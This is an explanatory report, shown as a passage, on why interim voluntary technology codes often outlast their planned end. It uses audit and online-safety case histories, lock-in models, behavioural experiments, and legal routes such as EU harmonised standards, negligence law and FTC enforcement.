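# Why interim soft-law codes for technology tend to become permanent

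## What an interim code is and what "permanent" can mean

Regulators, governments and industry groups often write voluntary codes to cover the period before a formal standard or law exists. They expect such a code to serve for months or, at most, a few years. In some fields, people still follow these codes decades later.

American auditing has a well-documented example of an interim code. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the firms that audit listed companies. The Board needed rules at once and had none of its own, so on 18 April 2003 it adopted the standards that the accounting profession had written for itself, as they stood on 16 April. In its release, which the profession's own body reprinted in its volume of professional standards (AICPA, 2004), the Board adopted them on an "initial, transitional basis". It undertook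 to review the standards one by one, after which it might "modify, repeal, replace or adopt permanently" each of them. It promised to draw up a schedule but set no deadline.

The part on quality control, meaning how an audit firm checks its own work, is still in force in early December 2026. A new standard, QC 1000, will replace it on 15 December 2026, according to the PCAOB's *Quality Control Standards* page. Prickett (2026), in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had approved late changes to QC 1000 without moving that date. By then, the interim text will have been in force for almost 23 years and eight months. The Board replaced some other parts sooner, though still after 21 years. CFO Dive reported that in 2024 the Board adopted new standards on an auditor's basic duties in place of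 interim rules from 2003.

The case is an imperfect example of interim soft law because, from 2003 on, the Board required registered firms to comply with the standards it had borrowed.

### The terms

Soft law means rules that set expectations but that no authority can directly enforce as law. One example is official advice on how much alcohol an adult can safely drink in a week, which doctors repeat but nobody is fined for ignoring. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) lists private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct, best practices and certification programmes as forms of soft law.

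Hard law means binding rules that courts or regulators can enforce, such as a speed limit. Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, adds that authorities issue hard law formally, through accepted procedures. On that view, the repeal of a rule is hard law too, since a legislature must follow the same steps to remove a rule as to make one.

Scholars disagree about where soft law ends and hard law begins, and some doubt that there is a border. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) review the debate in *Hard vs. Soft Law*. Many lawyers ask only whether a text is binding. Legal positivists hold that all law is binding by definition, so the term "soft law" makes no sense. Constructivists, who study how norms shape behaviour, care more about what happens after enactment and point out that compliance varies widely even among ordinary statutes. Shaffer and Pollack themselves favour a scale from the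 political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, on which a text is harder the more precise its rules are, the stronger the obligation it creates, and the more power it gives a third party to settle disputes.

Whether a text is legally binding is a good enough test for sorting texts here, because two people who apply it will usually agree. But it tests only legal form, and in most of the interesting cases a text's practical effect doesn't match its form.

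An interim code is a soft-law text that its authors present as temporary, to serve until a named or expected successor (a formal standard, law or policy) replaces it. For example, the manager of a block of flats might pin up provisional rules for the laundry room until the residents can meet and vote. The provisional rules are the interim code, and the rules the residents vote in are the successor.

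The UK government's *Interim code of practice on online child sexual exploitation and abuse* closely matches the definition. The government published it on 15 December 2020 with a companion code on terrorist content. It described both as "voluntary and non-binding" and meant them to guide companies until an online harms regulator was operating and issuing full codes. The successors came as planned. Section 41 of the Online Safety Act 2023 required Ofcom, the communications regulator, to issue codes on the same two subjects. After a consultation that drew more than 200 responses, Ofcom published its first codes in December 2024. These codes still only recommend measures, but the Act imposes duties that Ofcom can enforce.

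A standards body writes technical standards through a formal consensus procedure. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the paper sizes that let an A4 sheet from one country fit an A4 folder from another. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that such a body writes at the European Commission's request to show how to meet an EU law. Toy makers use the EN 71 series, for instance, to comply with EU toy safety law. Products that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, a benefit called the presumption of conformity.

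### Why authorities write interim codes

The usual reason is that companies bring a technology to market before legislators have worked out what to do about it. Writers on regulation call this lag the pacing problem. Thierer cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that technologies that used to have a two-year cycle can now be obsolete in six months.

Formal procedures take years. Multilateral treaties typically take decades to agree, according to *Influence of soft law grows in international governance* (Guruparan, 2021). Technical standards are quicker, but the default track in ISO's planning sheet for project managers still takes three years, and the accelerated track takes two. Much of that time goes into getting agreement. A proposal starts with a three-month ballot, in which it needs a simple majority of the committee's participating members, with at least five of them willing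 to nominate experts. Later, two thirds of the participating members have to approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes can go against it.

People who write a voluntary code can skip nearly all of this. They need no statute, and no national delegation can vote them down. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, for instance, finished in under a year. Adopting existing rules is faster still. Congress let the SEC approve the PCAOB's interim standards outside the normal rulemaking procedure, so the Board could adopt the profession's rules as they had stood two days earlier.

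Marchant lists several attractions of codes besides speed. Authors can revise a code quickly and try more than one approach at once. They can work outside an agency's legal remit, which matters when a technology raises concerns that no existing agency covers. A code can also apply across borders. Governments hesitate to hold back a new industry while other countries compete for it, and a code lets them act without seeming to hold it back.

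A code can also serve as a trial run for the law. The UK government planned to share with the future regulator what companies learned from the interim codes. In 2018 a House of Lords report, quoted by Marchant, recommended a cross-sector AI code that "could provide the basis for statutory regulation" if the need arose.

Marchant still calls soft law a second-best solution. Only responsible companies comply, the wording is often too vague to check, and a code can give the false impression that somebody is dealing with a problem. In 2019 he thought it safe to say that, short of a disaster, comprehensive AI regulation would not come for some time. The EU adopted its AI Act five years later. The regulatory gap that a code covers can therefore close sooner than a careful observer expects.

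The pacing problem is a good explanation of why codes come before legislation, but a much weaker one of why they last. Once a technology settles down, legislators have time to catch up. If the code is still the working rule by then, something other than the speed of change is keeping it in place.

On another view, it is no failure for a soft-law code to last. Thierer regards soft law as the new norm for governing information technology in the United States, and he quotes two former Commerce Department officials, Lawrence Strickling and Jonah Force Hill, who observe that the organisers of some multi-stakeholder processes intend them to last for decades. A thirty-year-old voluntary code may have been meant to last that long, so age alone is poor evidence that a temporary text became permanent.

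### Three senses of "permanent"

People who say that interim codes become permanent can mean quite different things by it.

A code may be called permanent because it outlasts its planned end. The date passes, or the expected event occurs, and people go on using the old text. This is persistence, and it requires a planned end to measure against. The 2003 audit standards don't strictly qualify, even after 23 years, because the Board tied their end to its own review and never set a date for finishing it.

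"Permanent" can mean that legislators or a standards body copy the content of a code into a law or a formal standard. The original text can then disappear while its content remains. Guruparan describes a partial case. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set a non-binding standard for how companies should look for and prevent human rights abuses in their operations. Many companies were slow to respond, and some governments turned parts of the method into binding law. France did so in 2017, and Germany did so with a supply chain act passed in 2021.

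Or they may mean that a code binds in practice while it stays voluntary on paper. Such a code is usually called a de facto rule. One of the older definitions of soft law, by the legal scholar Francis Snyder, allows for this. It describes rules of conduct that in principle have no legally binding force "but which nevertheless may have practical effects" (quoted in Shaffer and Pollack). Marchant explains that an insurer can make a risk management programme a condition of cover, as some did for nanotechnology. A research funder can make its grants depend on a set of guidelines, and a business partner can insist on certification. A company that needs the insurance, the grant or the contract then has little choice but to comply.

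The term hardening covers the last two senses, since in both a voluntary text becomes binding in law or in practice. Hardening differs from persistence, because a code can persist for years with hardly anybody obeying it, or harden well before its planned end.

Which sense of "permanent" one chooses affects the answer to the main question. If a legislature copies a good interim code into statute, the code has done its job, and it seems wrong to count it as a temporary rule that was never replaced. But the people who wrote the code in a hurry, perhaps with the regulated companies taking part, have then determined the content of the law. Someone worried about who gets to write rules will count that as permanence, while someone worried about outdated rules won't. Both views are reasonable, so codes copied into statute need to be counted separately from interim codes that were never replaced.

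Shaffer and Pollack point out that it's clearer to ask which states or other parties use a legal instrument, and for what purpose, than to treat the instrument itself as an actor. The same applies to codes, which last because somebody renews them, cites them, requires them in contracts, or never writes a successor.

### Four outcomes and five facts

Every interim code in the case histories falls under one of four outcomes:

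- Persisted: people still use the code after the date or event that should have ended it.
- Absorbed: legislators or a standards body wrote most of its content into the successor.
- Replaced: a successor with substantially new content took over, and the code went out of use.
- Abandoned: the code went out of use and no successor came.

The PCAOB's 2003 list (modify, repeal, replace, adopt permanently) comes close to this one, but it omits leaving a standard where it is, which is largely what the Board did with quality control for two decades. Five of the six membership requirements that the Board carried over from an AICPA section in 2003 are still on its page in 2026.

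The line between absorbed and replaced is a matter of degree, and some cases could go either way. A successor nearly always keeps something.

This report gives the start year, stated end condition, planned duration, actual duration and outcome of each case. Here they are for the two examples so far.

| | US interim quality control standards | UK interim code on child sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Start year | 2003 | 2020 |
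| Stated end condition | The Board finishes its review | A regulator is operating and issues full codes |
| Planned length | None given | None given |
| Actual length | 23 years 8 months (to 15 December 2026) | About 4 years (to Ofcom's first codes) |
| Outcome | Replaced | Replaced |

The same word describes the outcome in both cases, but the durations need to be given too, because one successor took about six times as long to arrive as the other.

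The label "interim" is an unreliable guide, because some of the most famous cases never carried it. The UN principles didn't, although their backers expected binding measures to follow, and neither did several other texts that people now cite as stopgaps that became permanent. Calling such a text interim means inferring an intention in hindsight, so the case histories note where the drafters never presented a text as temporary.

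A document labelled "interim" may also not have been meant as a stopgap. According to the ITU's *Referencing TIA documents* page, "Interim Standard" was one of the document types of the Telecommunications Industry Association, a US standards body. Its Interim Standard 95 defined a digital mobile phone system that still held 10 to 15 per cent of the world market in 2007. The title doesn't prove that anyone expected the document to be replaced soon, though someone may have.

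### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle whether interim codes tend to become permanent. These are the kinds available:

- Formal models can show that persistence follows from a few stated assumptions, such as a cost of switching, but not that those assumptions hold for a given regulator or industry.
- Experiments can show that people in a controlled setting stick with a rule after the reason for it has gone, though a participant in a laboratory has far less at stake than a ministry or a company.
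- Legal texts can establish what the authors planned and what status a code has on paper, and they are silent on whether anyone follows it.
- Case histories can trace who kept a code going and why, but writers choose cases because they are striking, so even a long row of them gives no rate.
- Counts of temporary rules can give a rate, but mostly for statutes and regulations with a fixed expiry date, which are easier to count than voluntary codes and may well behave differently.
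- Current AI documents, such as the EU code and the safety frameworks of the leading companies, let one watch the process while it happens, and they are too young to have an outcome.

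## Models of why a temporary rule persists, and experiments that test them

Companies can keep using a stopgap code even when all of them would do better under its replacement. This can happen because a shared rule is worth more to each user the more others use it, so the first company to switch would be the only one using the new code.

### Ten firms and a better standard

Ten firms follow a voluntary code. Following it is worth 10 to each firm, plus 1 for each other firm that follows it, because firms with the same rules can use the same auditors and trust each other's paperwork. Then a better standard comes out, worth 18 to each firm that adopts it, plus 1 for each other firm that uses it. Switching costs a firm 6, say for retraining staff and rewriting manuals.

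If everyone stays, each firm gets 10 + 9 = 19. If everyone moves, each gets 18 + 9 − 6 = 21, so all of them would prefer that. But the first firm to move gets only 18 − 6 = 12, because no other firm uses the new standard yet. When k of the other nine firms have moved, a firm gets 19 − k by staying and 12 + k by moving, so moving is better only when k is at least 4.

| Other firms that have moved | Stay on the code | Move to the standard | Stay, once the code has lost its legal protection |
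|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 12 | 11 |
| 1 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 21 | 2 |

No firm moves away from the interim code, and none is making a mistake, because a firm that moved alone would lose by it. If every firm had moved, that would be stable too, since a firm that went back alone would also lose.

Neither the switching cost nor the network benefit (the extra 1 per fellow user) does much on its own to keep firms from moving. Without the network benefit, each firm compares 12 with 10 and moves at once. Without the switching cost, a firm that moves alone gets 18 instead of 19, so it stays, but it would move if one other firm did too. With both, it moves only if at least four others do.

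Now suppose that regulators stop being lenient with firms that follow the code. Staying with it is now worth 2 instead of 10, plus the usual 1 per fellow user. The first firm to move gets 12, compared with 11 for staying. The second gets 13, compared with 10, and the gap grows with each move. All ten firms end up with 21 each, which is 2 more than they had before the regulators ended their leniency.

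A smaller push might not have worked. If the base payoff for staying had dropped from 10 to 5, a firm with nine others still on the code would get 14 for staying and 12 for moving, so the code would survive. The number of firms that have to move before the rest follow would fall only from four to two.

### Switching costs and network benefits

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the general version for technologies. In his model, people choose between two technologies, A and B, one after another and in random order. Some prefer A and others B, but both technologies gain value with each user. Suppose the people who prefer B value it at 5 more than A, and each earlier user of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Once A leads by more than ten users, everyone chooses A, including the people who prefer B. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, found that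 the result can be inefficient even though each choice was rational, and that modest policy measures can't always shift it once it has locked in. With the ten firms, for example, a subsidy of 3 for each mover would achieve nothing, since the first mover would get 15, against 19 for staying.

In 1890, before the mathematics was worked out, Alfred Marshall guessed that a market of this kind would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", as the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page recounts. The idea also applies beyond products. The encyclopaedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. A code of practice is more like a gauge than a product, because nobody sells it and users mostly care that it matches what others use.

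Political scientists took over the argument under the name path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching becomes harder over time. This is narrower than the common usage, which often means little more than "history matters". He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls eventually stabilises at a value that could be almost anything, and the first few draws largely determine it.

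Pierson takes from Arthur four conditions that produce a self-reinforcing process, and interim codes can meet all of them. Set-up costs are high when a company has to build a compliance department before it can follow the code at all. People learn the code by using it, so the existing code gets easier to use every year. Coordination matters because auditors, insurers and customers refer to the same document. And companies act on what they expect others to do, so a widespread belief that the code will last helps to make it last.

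If this is why codes persist, they should last longest where users depend heavily on one another and have spent the most on complying. When companies do abandon such a code, they should do so quickly, after somebody sets a common date for leaving. If they instead left gradually, one by one, that would count against the explanation.

However, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that an industry can't get stuck on an inferior standard, a condition they called excess inertia, if the firms want the same thing and know that they do. If the ten firms decide in turn, once each, with everyone's payoffs public, the first firm can work out that if it moves, the second will find it worth moving too, and so on down the line. It therefore moves, and they all end on 21.

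The trap returns as soon as the first firm doubts that the others will follow. Suppose it thinks that either all nine will follow or none will. Moving then yields 21 or 12 and staying yields 19, so moving is better only if the firm is more than 78 per cent sure of being followed. Farrell and Saloner also found that letting firms announce their intentions removes the inertia when they all want to switch, but can make it worse when their preferences differ.

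This weakens the argument as applied to small, well-organised industries. Ten banks that meet every month in a trade association have little reason to remain unsure about each other, so if they keep an old code for twenty years, another explanation is more likely. The argument applies better to ten thousand website owners who have never met.

A government can also end the uncertainty by making everyone switch at the same time. Pierson cites Britain's shift to metric units, which separate choices in the market could hardly have produced. He considers it a modest case, because the costs of switching were low and the main problem was coordination.

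### Legislators with little time and people who can block them

An interim code can't be replaced until someone writes its successor. A parliament can pass only a limited number of bills in a session, and a field that already has a working code will usually look less urgent than one that has none.

Pierson adds that politicians discount the distant future more heavily than investors do. He quotes a remark attributed to David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" by fixing a pension shortfall expected around 2010. Replacing a code is unattractive for the same reason, because the drafting, lobbying and complaints come now and most of the benefits come after the next election.

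Political systems also give many people the power to block change. Pierson mentions the unanimity requirements in the European Union and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution. Designers often build in such obstacles to stop rivals from undoing their work. A successor rule that needs five independent approvals, each 90 per cent likely, has only a 59 per cent chance of passing.

Pierson's argument is about binding institutions and policies, and it works differently for soft law. No supermajority rule protects a voluntary code, and its authors could withdraw it at any time. The obstacles instead make it hard to adopt a replacement. A code can therefore outlive its purpose even if nobody defends it, as long as enough people object to some part of any proposed replacement.

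If blocked votes keep an interim rule in place, the wait for a replacement should grow with the number of approvals required, and replacements should tend to come after a scandal or under a deadline set in a higher law. The American audit standards fit only the second prediction. The PCAOB needed only its own vote and the SEC's approval to replace them, yet it took more than two decades to replace some of them. Scarce attention explains that delay better than blocked votes do.

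### Companies that gain from the old text

The ten firms in the model are identical, unlike real firms. Suppose one of them helped to write the code around its own procedures, so that staying is worth 15 to it instead of 10. It gets 24 if everyone stays and 21 if everyone moves, so it has a reason to oppose a change that the other nine want. If it sits on the committee that drafts the successor, it may be able to delay that change for years.

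Pierson describes how such an advantage can grow when people with the authority to set rules use it to change the rules in their own favour. A small initial difference in power may widen until open conflict is no longer necessary. An outsider who then sees that no one is contesting the code may assume it is popular.

People who first oppose a rule can also end up defending it. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, give the example of German trade unions, which opposed a system of training inside firms in the late nineteenth century. As the unions filled with workers who had qualified through that system, they came to want to keep and control it.

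A rule may not need many active defenders to survive. Mahoney and Thelen describe "opportunists," who don't care much whether a rule lasts and make the best of it. Opposing the rule would take effort, so they leave it alone, which in practice helps those who want to keep it. Mahoney and Thelen also describe a "parasitic" type, who exploit a rule while undermining its purpose, and who do well where everyone expects conformity but nobody can enforce it. Many voluntary codes fit these conditions. A company that advertises its adherence to a code but quietly ignores half of it has good reason to want the code to stay in place and remain voluntary.

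The clearest sign of this mechanism would be that the companies best adapted to a code defend it hardest. They object to new content, so they might willingly accept a law that copies the code. Where incumbents are in charge, many codes should therefore be absorbed into their successors and few replaced by something different.

### New rules on top of old ones

Officials who can't remove an old text can often add to it. Mahoney and Thelen call this layering and distinguish it from three other ways institutions change slowly. In displacement, new rules push out the old ones. In drift, the rules stay the same, but their effect changes because circumstances change. In conversion, people reinterpret the same words for a new purpose.

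Their example of layering is European pensions. Social Democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public schemes but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary private pensions alongside, which the conservatives hope will matter more in the long run. Even small additions, made over decades, can change the whole system.

The kind of change to expect depends on how easily defenders of the old rule can block its removal and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

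| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders can hardly block change | Displacement | Conversion |

A precise code with strong defenders should acquire supplements, annexes and cross-references while its core text stays. Many voluntary codes are vague, however, and the theory suggests that vague codes with strong defenders will drift. Their text stays the same as the technology changes, so they cover less and less of what companies do. The old text is removed only in displacement, which requires both weak defenders and clear wording.

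The theory is awkward to test because the old rules remain in place in three of its four types by definition, so anyone who sorts cases this way will find persistence almost everywhere. Mahoney and Thelen present their claims as broad propositions, which seems right. Their more specific claim, that people add to precise codes and neglect vague ones, is more useful because a case history could show the opposite.

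Layering also makes it harder to say when a code ended. Suppose a 2010 law requires companies to follow a 1995 code "together with" twelve new requirements. Under the definitions used here, the code persisted because its text is still in use, even though perhaps only a fifth of the obligations come from it.

### Soft law as a planned first step

The mechanisms so far explain why codes stay in place, but some drafters expect law to replace their codes, and sometimes they're right. In a passage that Shaffer and Pollack quote, Abbott and Snidal describe soft law as sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but often preferable on its own terms.

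Which of the two is more likely depends partly on how tempting it is to cheat. According to the scholars whom Shaffer and Pollack survey, states tend to choose hard law where the gains from cooperation are large and cheating would do a lot of damage, because breaking a binding commitment has worse consequences for the state that breaks it. They tend to choose soft law where many parties have to agree, the facts are uncertain or ratification at home would be difficult. So a code should be more likely to become binding once the facts are clearer and someone has been caught exploiting it.

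Shaffer and Pollack think this literature is incomplete because states also use hard and soft law against each other. Most scholars, whatever their school, had treated the two as alternatives or as complements, with the soft text leading up to the hard one or filling in its details. In Shaffer and Pollack's account, soft law tends to develop into hard law in the expected way where powerful states agree. Where they disagree about who should bear the costs, each promotes the texts and forums that suit it, and one side may back a soft-law text to weaken a binding rule. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods.

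Shaffer and Pollack (2011) later found the same pattern in two security disputes, one of them over the use of force in humanitarian intervention. States and other groups used non-binding declarations to undermine long-standing binding norms, which made the law less clear.

For interim codes, this means that agreement among the main parties should matter more than the label or the planned date. If they agree, the law should arrive more or less on schedule and take over much of the code's content. If they don't, the side that dislikes the coming law has a reason to keep the code in place as a substitute. The theory concerns states, which mostly can't outvote one another, whereas a national parliament can legislate over the objections of the companies it regulates. Disagreement should therefore be a weaker obstacle to domestic law. The UK's interim code on child sexual abuse, which was replaced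 by statutory codes after about four years, is one case consistent with this.

### What people do in experiments

All five mechanisms could be at work in a single case. Unlike historians, experimenters can remove one of them and observe what happens, at least on a small scale.

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested whether people favour an option merely because it is already in place. They gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, students had to invest a large inheritance in one of four ways, such as high-risk shares or treasury bills. Some students read only that description, while others also read that most of the money was already in one of the four and that moving it would cost next to nothing. Across the questions, students chose an option more often when the text presented it as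 the status quo.

The effect was moderate. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate its size with an election between two candidates who would each get half the votes if neither held the office. They estimate that an incumbent would win this election by 59 to 41, and that a candidate with only 39 per cent support on neutral terms could narrowly win as the incumbent. They also looked at real decisions, including Harvard employees' choice of health plans, and found that people mostly kept the plan they had, while newer staff were more likely to choose recently added ones.

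This matters for codes because the questionnaires left out almost everything in the ten-firm example. The students had no fellow users to lose, switching cost them almost nothing, and the old option still did better. But a shift from 50 to 59 per cent is only enough to change close decisions, so a clearly better successor should overcome it easily.

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues (2018) studied how many people it takes to overturn a shared habit. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both partners a photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. Partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody saw what the rest of the group was doing, yet each group soon settled on one name.

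The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name and made up between about 15 and 35 per cent of a group. The old name survived when confederates were less than a quarter of the group, but most of the other members switched to the new one when they reached a quarter. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference.

Each of the ten firms needed four of the other nine to move, or 44 per cent, so the laboratory groups were easier to tip. This is probably because typing a new name takes no effort and people judged what was normal from their latest partners. Some happened to meet several confederates in a row and switched, and then they pushed others in the same direction. In the researchers' model, the critical share depends on how far back people remember, so a quarter is the result for these groups, not a general threshold.

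Both experiments support a causal conclusion, which case histories rarely do, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect. They show that people favour an option because it is already in place, and that a small, stubborn minority can abruptly overturn a convention it had previously failed to move at all. They don't show what threshold would apply to an industry. The participants had little at stake and decided as individuals, whereas a company decides through managers, lawyers and accountants. These people might correct each other's bias, or they might all have to agree, which would add to the inertia. Firms also differ in size, so one dominant buyer that insists on the new standard may have more effect than a quarter of all the suppliers together.

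The confederates also lost nothing they cared about when their choices didn't match, whereas a firm that behaves the same way loses money every day until the others follow. The experiments resemble regulation even less, since neither included anyone who could order a change or neglect to write the new rule.

### Whether the old code is simply good enough

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that most old codes survive because they work. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made a similar objection to path dependence in 1995. In Pierson's summary, they argue that only mistakes people could have avoided or could still correct matter, and that such mistakes are rare in markets because someone can patent a better technology, raise money and carry it through the unprofitable early years.

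Pierson replies that the argument, whatever its merits for products, hardly applies to institutions, because nobody can patent a better institution or use it to raise venture capital. The same is true of codes, since whoever writes an improved one has to do the work of persuading everyone to adopt it, while all its users benefit.

But the sceptic is right that keeping an old code can be reasonable. If the switching cost for the ten firms rises from 6 to 9, a general move leaves each firm with 18, less than the 19 it already has, so they all do better by staying. In this example, the firms are trapped only if the switching cost is below 8. An outsider who can't see the costs couldn't tell the two cases apart, because in both, ten firms keep an old code while a better standard goes unused.

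So a code's age doesn't show that its users are trapped. Pierson also warns against the opposite inference, that a rule must serve some useful purpose because it exists. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to find out how high the switching costs were and whether users were asking for a successor before they had to switch. Users' satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence that they had been trapped, because by then they have already incurred the switching costs and would lose the new standard's advantages by going back.

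New entrants have nothing to switch from, so their choices are a neater test when network benefits are small, as with health plans, where it hardly matters what one's colleagues chose. The test fails when network benefits are large. An eleventh firm would get 10 + 10 = 20 from joining the code and 18 from the new standard, which no other firm has adopted, so it too would choose the code.

Whether a standard is "good enough" also depends on whose interests are counted. The sums above include only the ten firms' gains and losses. If the better standard would mainly have protected their customers, staying with the current one could be best for the firms and still leave the customers worse off.

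## How a voluntary code gains legal force

In the ten-firm example, the firms gave up their old code once regulators stopped being lenient with those who followed it. A voluntary code can gain that kind of advantage in at least six ways. Legislators can make the code the easy way to comply with a law, or copy it into the law. Judges can accept it as evidence of reasonable care, and judges in the EU must consider some non-binding texts. A consumer regulator can treat a broken promise to follow the code as deception. Customers, insurers and public buyers can require it in a contract.

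One clear statute or ruling proves that a code can become binding in a given way, but not that codes usually do. Judges see only the disputes that someone thought worth a lawsuit, and a code that everybody ignores seldom leads to one.

### An easier way to show compliance

The mildest method, known as "comply or explain", leaves the code voluntary but makes those who depart from it justify themselves. British listing rules, for example, require a company to report whether it followed the UK Corporate Governance Code and to give reasons where it didn't. The code recommends that a chair step down after nine years on the board, but a company may keep its chair for eleven if it tells its shareholders why. Regulators mostly leave shareholders to decide whether an explanation is good enough, so the code's strictness depends on them.

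The presumption of conformity in EU product law is a bigger reward for following the text. EN 13242, a standard for crushed stone and similar materials, shows how a text acquires it. That standard fell under a directive on construction products, which the EU has since replaced.

1. Legislators set essential requirements in general terms, such as that products must be fit for use in safe buildings.
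2. On 6 July 1998, the European Commission asked the standards body CEN to turn those requirements into measurable properties. CEN had to submit a work programme within three months and report on its progress every year.
3. A CEN committee drafted the standard, and CEN approved it on 23 September 2002.
4. On 27 March 2003, the Commission published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, it was an ordinary voluntary standard.
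5. From then on, authorities had to presume that stone meeting the standard also met the directive's requirements, so the manufacturer could put the CE mark on it.
6. Member states couldn't impose extra requirements of their own on such products. Germany did so for several construction products and lost in the Court of Justice in 2014.

A manufacturer could still ignore the standard and prove in some other way that its stone met the directive. But it then had to pay for its own evidence and persuade officials who could judge everyone else's stone by the standard.

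EU legislators knew that a voluntary code is hard to refuse when the law presumes that anyone who follows it complies. Directive 98/34, a 1998 directive on national technical rules, included national laws that gave a code this status in its category of "de facto" technical regulations. Governments had to send drafts of these laws to the Commission, as they did for openly compulsory rules. The EU's AI Act similarly lets companies rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard comes out.

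### Why harmonised standards are part of EU law

The standard EN 13242 ended up in court because of a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built it on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. In 2011 the Irish High Court attributed the damage to pyrite, a mineral that contains sulphur, in the stone. When Irish Asphalt appealed, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard, given that a private body had written it.

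In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard "forms part of EU law". Its main reason was that officials have to check a product against the standard to know whether the product is presumed to comply with the law. The Court added that the European Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting, and that the standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it. The Court reached this conclusion even though manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways.

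This shocked lawyers. *The EP’s ‘European Standards’ Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017) reports that as late as 2014 they had thought it self-evident that technical standards were voluntary and would never count as EU law.

A later case, brought by two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, extended the ruling. They had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused because standards bodies hold the copyright and sell the texts. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice decided for the organisations, in a judgment Kanevskaia calls a landmark in *Is it really all about the money*. The judges reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and can spell out people's rights and duties, and that people must be able to read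 the law that applies to them.

Lawyers still disagree about how far this goes. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the 2016 ruling concerned only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That is a fair reading of the 2016 case alone, but it is harder to defend after the 2024 ruling, in which the judges used the same premise to settle a quite different question. Neither ruling made the standards compulsory.

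### Evidence of reasonable care

An injured person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. An industry code is an obvious standard for judging this, because it records what people in the trade considered careful.

The leading American case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), concerned an unwritten custom. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. A radio forecast would have warned the crews, but their receivers were privately owned and didn't work. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit still held the tugs' owner responsible. He wrote that a good set cost little and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Common practice is usually careful practice, he reasoned, but courts "must in the end say what is required".

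American courts treat written codes in much the same way. *Industry Standards*, a chapter in a legal handbook, quotes the Colorado Supreme Court's 1992 conclusion that a blood bank's compliance with federal recommendations and its profession's guidelines was some evidence of due care but not conclusive proof. New Mexico has a model jury instruction to the same effect, reproduced in NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*. In many states, by contrast, breaking a safety statute establishes negligence by itself.

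In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American decisions and found that following a standard almost never settled a case and that departing from one was rarely enough to lose it. The survey covers only reported decisions, so it would not capture a company that obeys a code for years because its lawyers fear a trial that never happens.

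This method gives companies mixed incentives. A company that falls short of the current code will have to justify its conduct to a jury, so it has a reason to comply. But an obviously outdated code is a weak defence, and Hand's tug owner would presumably have lost even if a written code had made radios optional. A company that worries about lawsuits should therefore want to replace an old code, or at least do more than the code requires.

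### Broken promises

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". If a company announces that it follows a code and doesn't, the announcement may be deceptive. The FTC has to show that the announcement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The company is bound by its own statement, so the same code can be enforceable against one firm and not against a competitor that made no such statement.

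The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog described how this worked for privacy in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). From the late 1990s, the FTC held websites to their own privacy policies. Nearly every company it accused settled, so there were hardly any court judgments, and lawyers studied the settlements as if they were precedents. In their account, the FTC gradually went beyond enforcing explicit promises and began to expect certain practices of every company, often ones already common in the industry.

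In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million after the FTC accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC also accused Google of misrepresentation for advertising its membership of the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members promise to follow a code on disclosing what data they collect.

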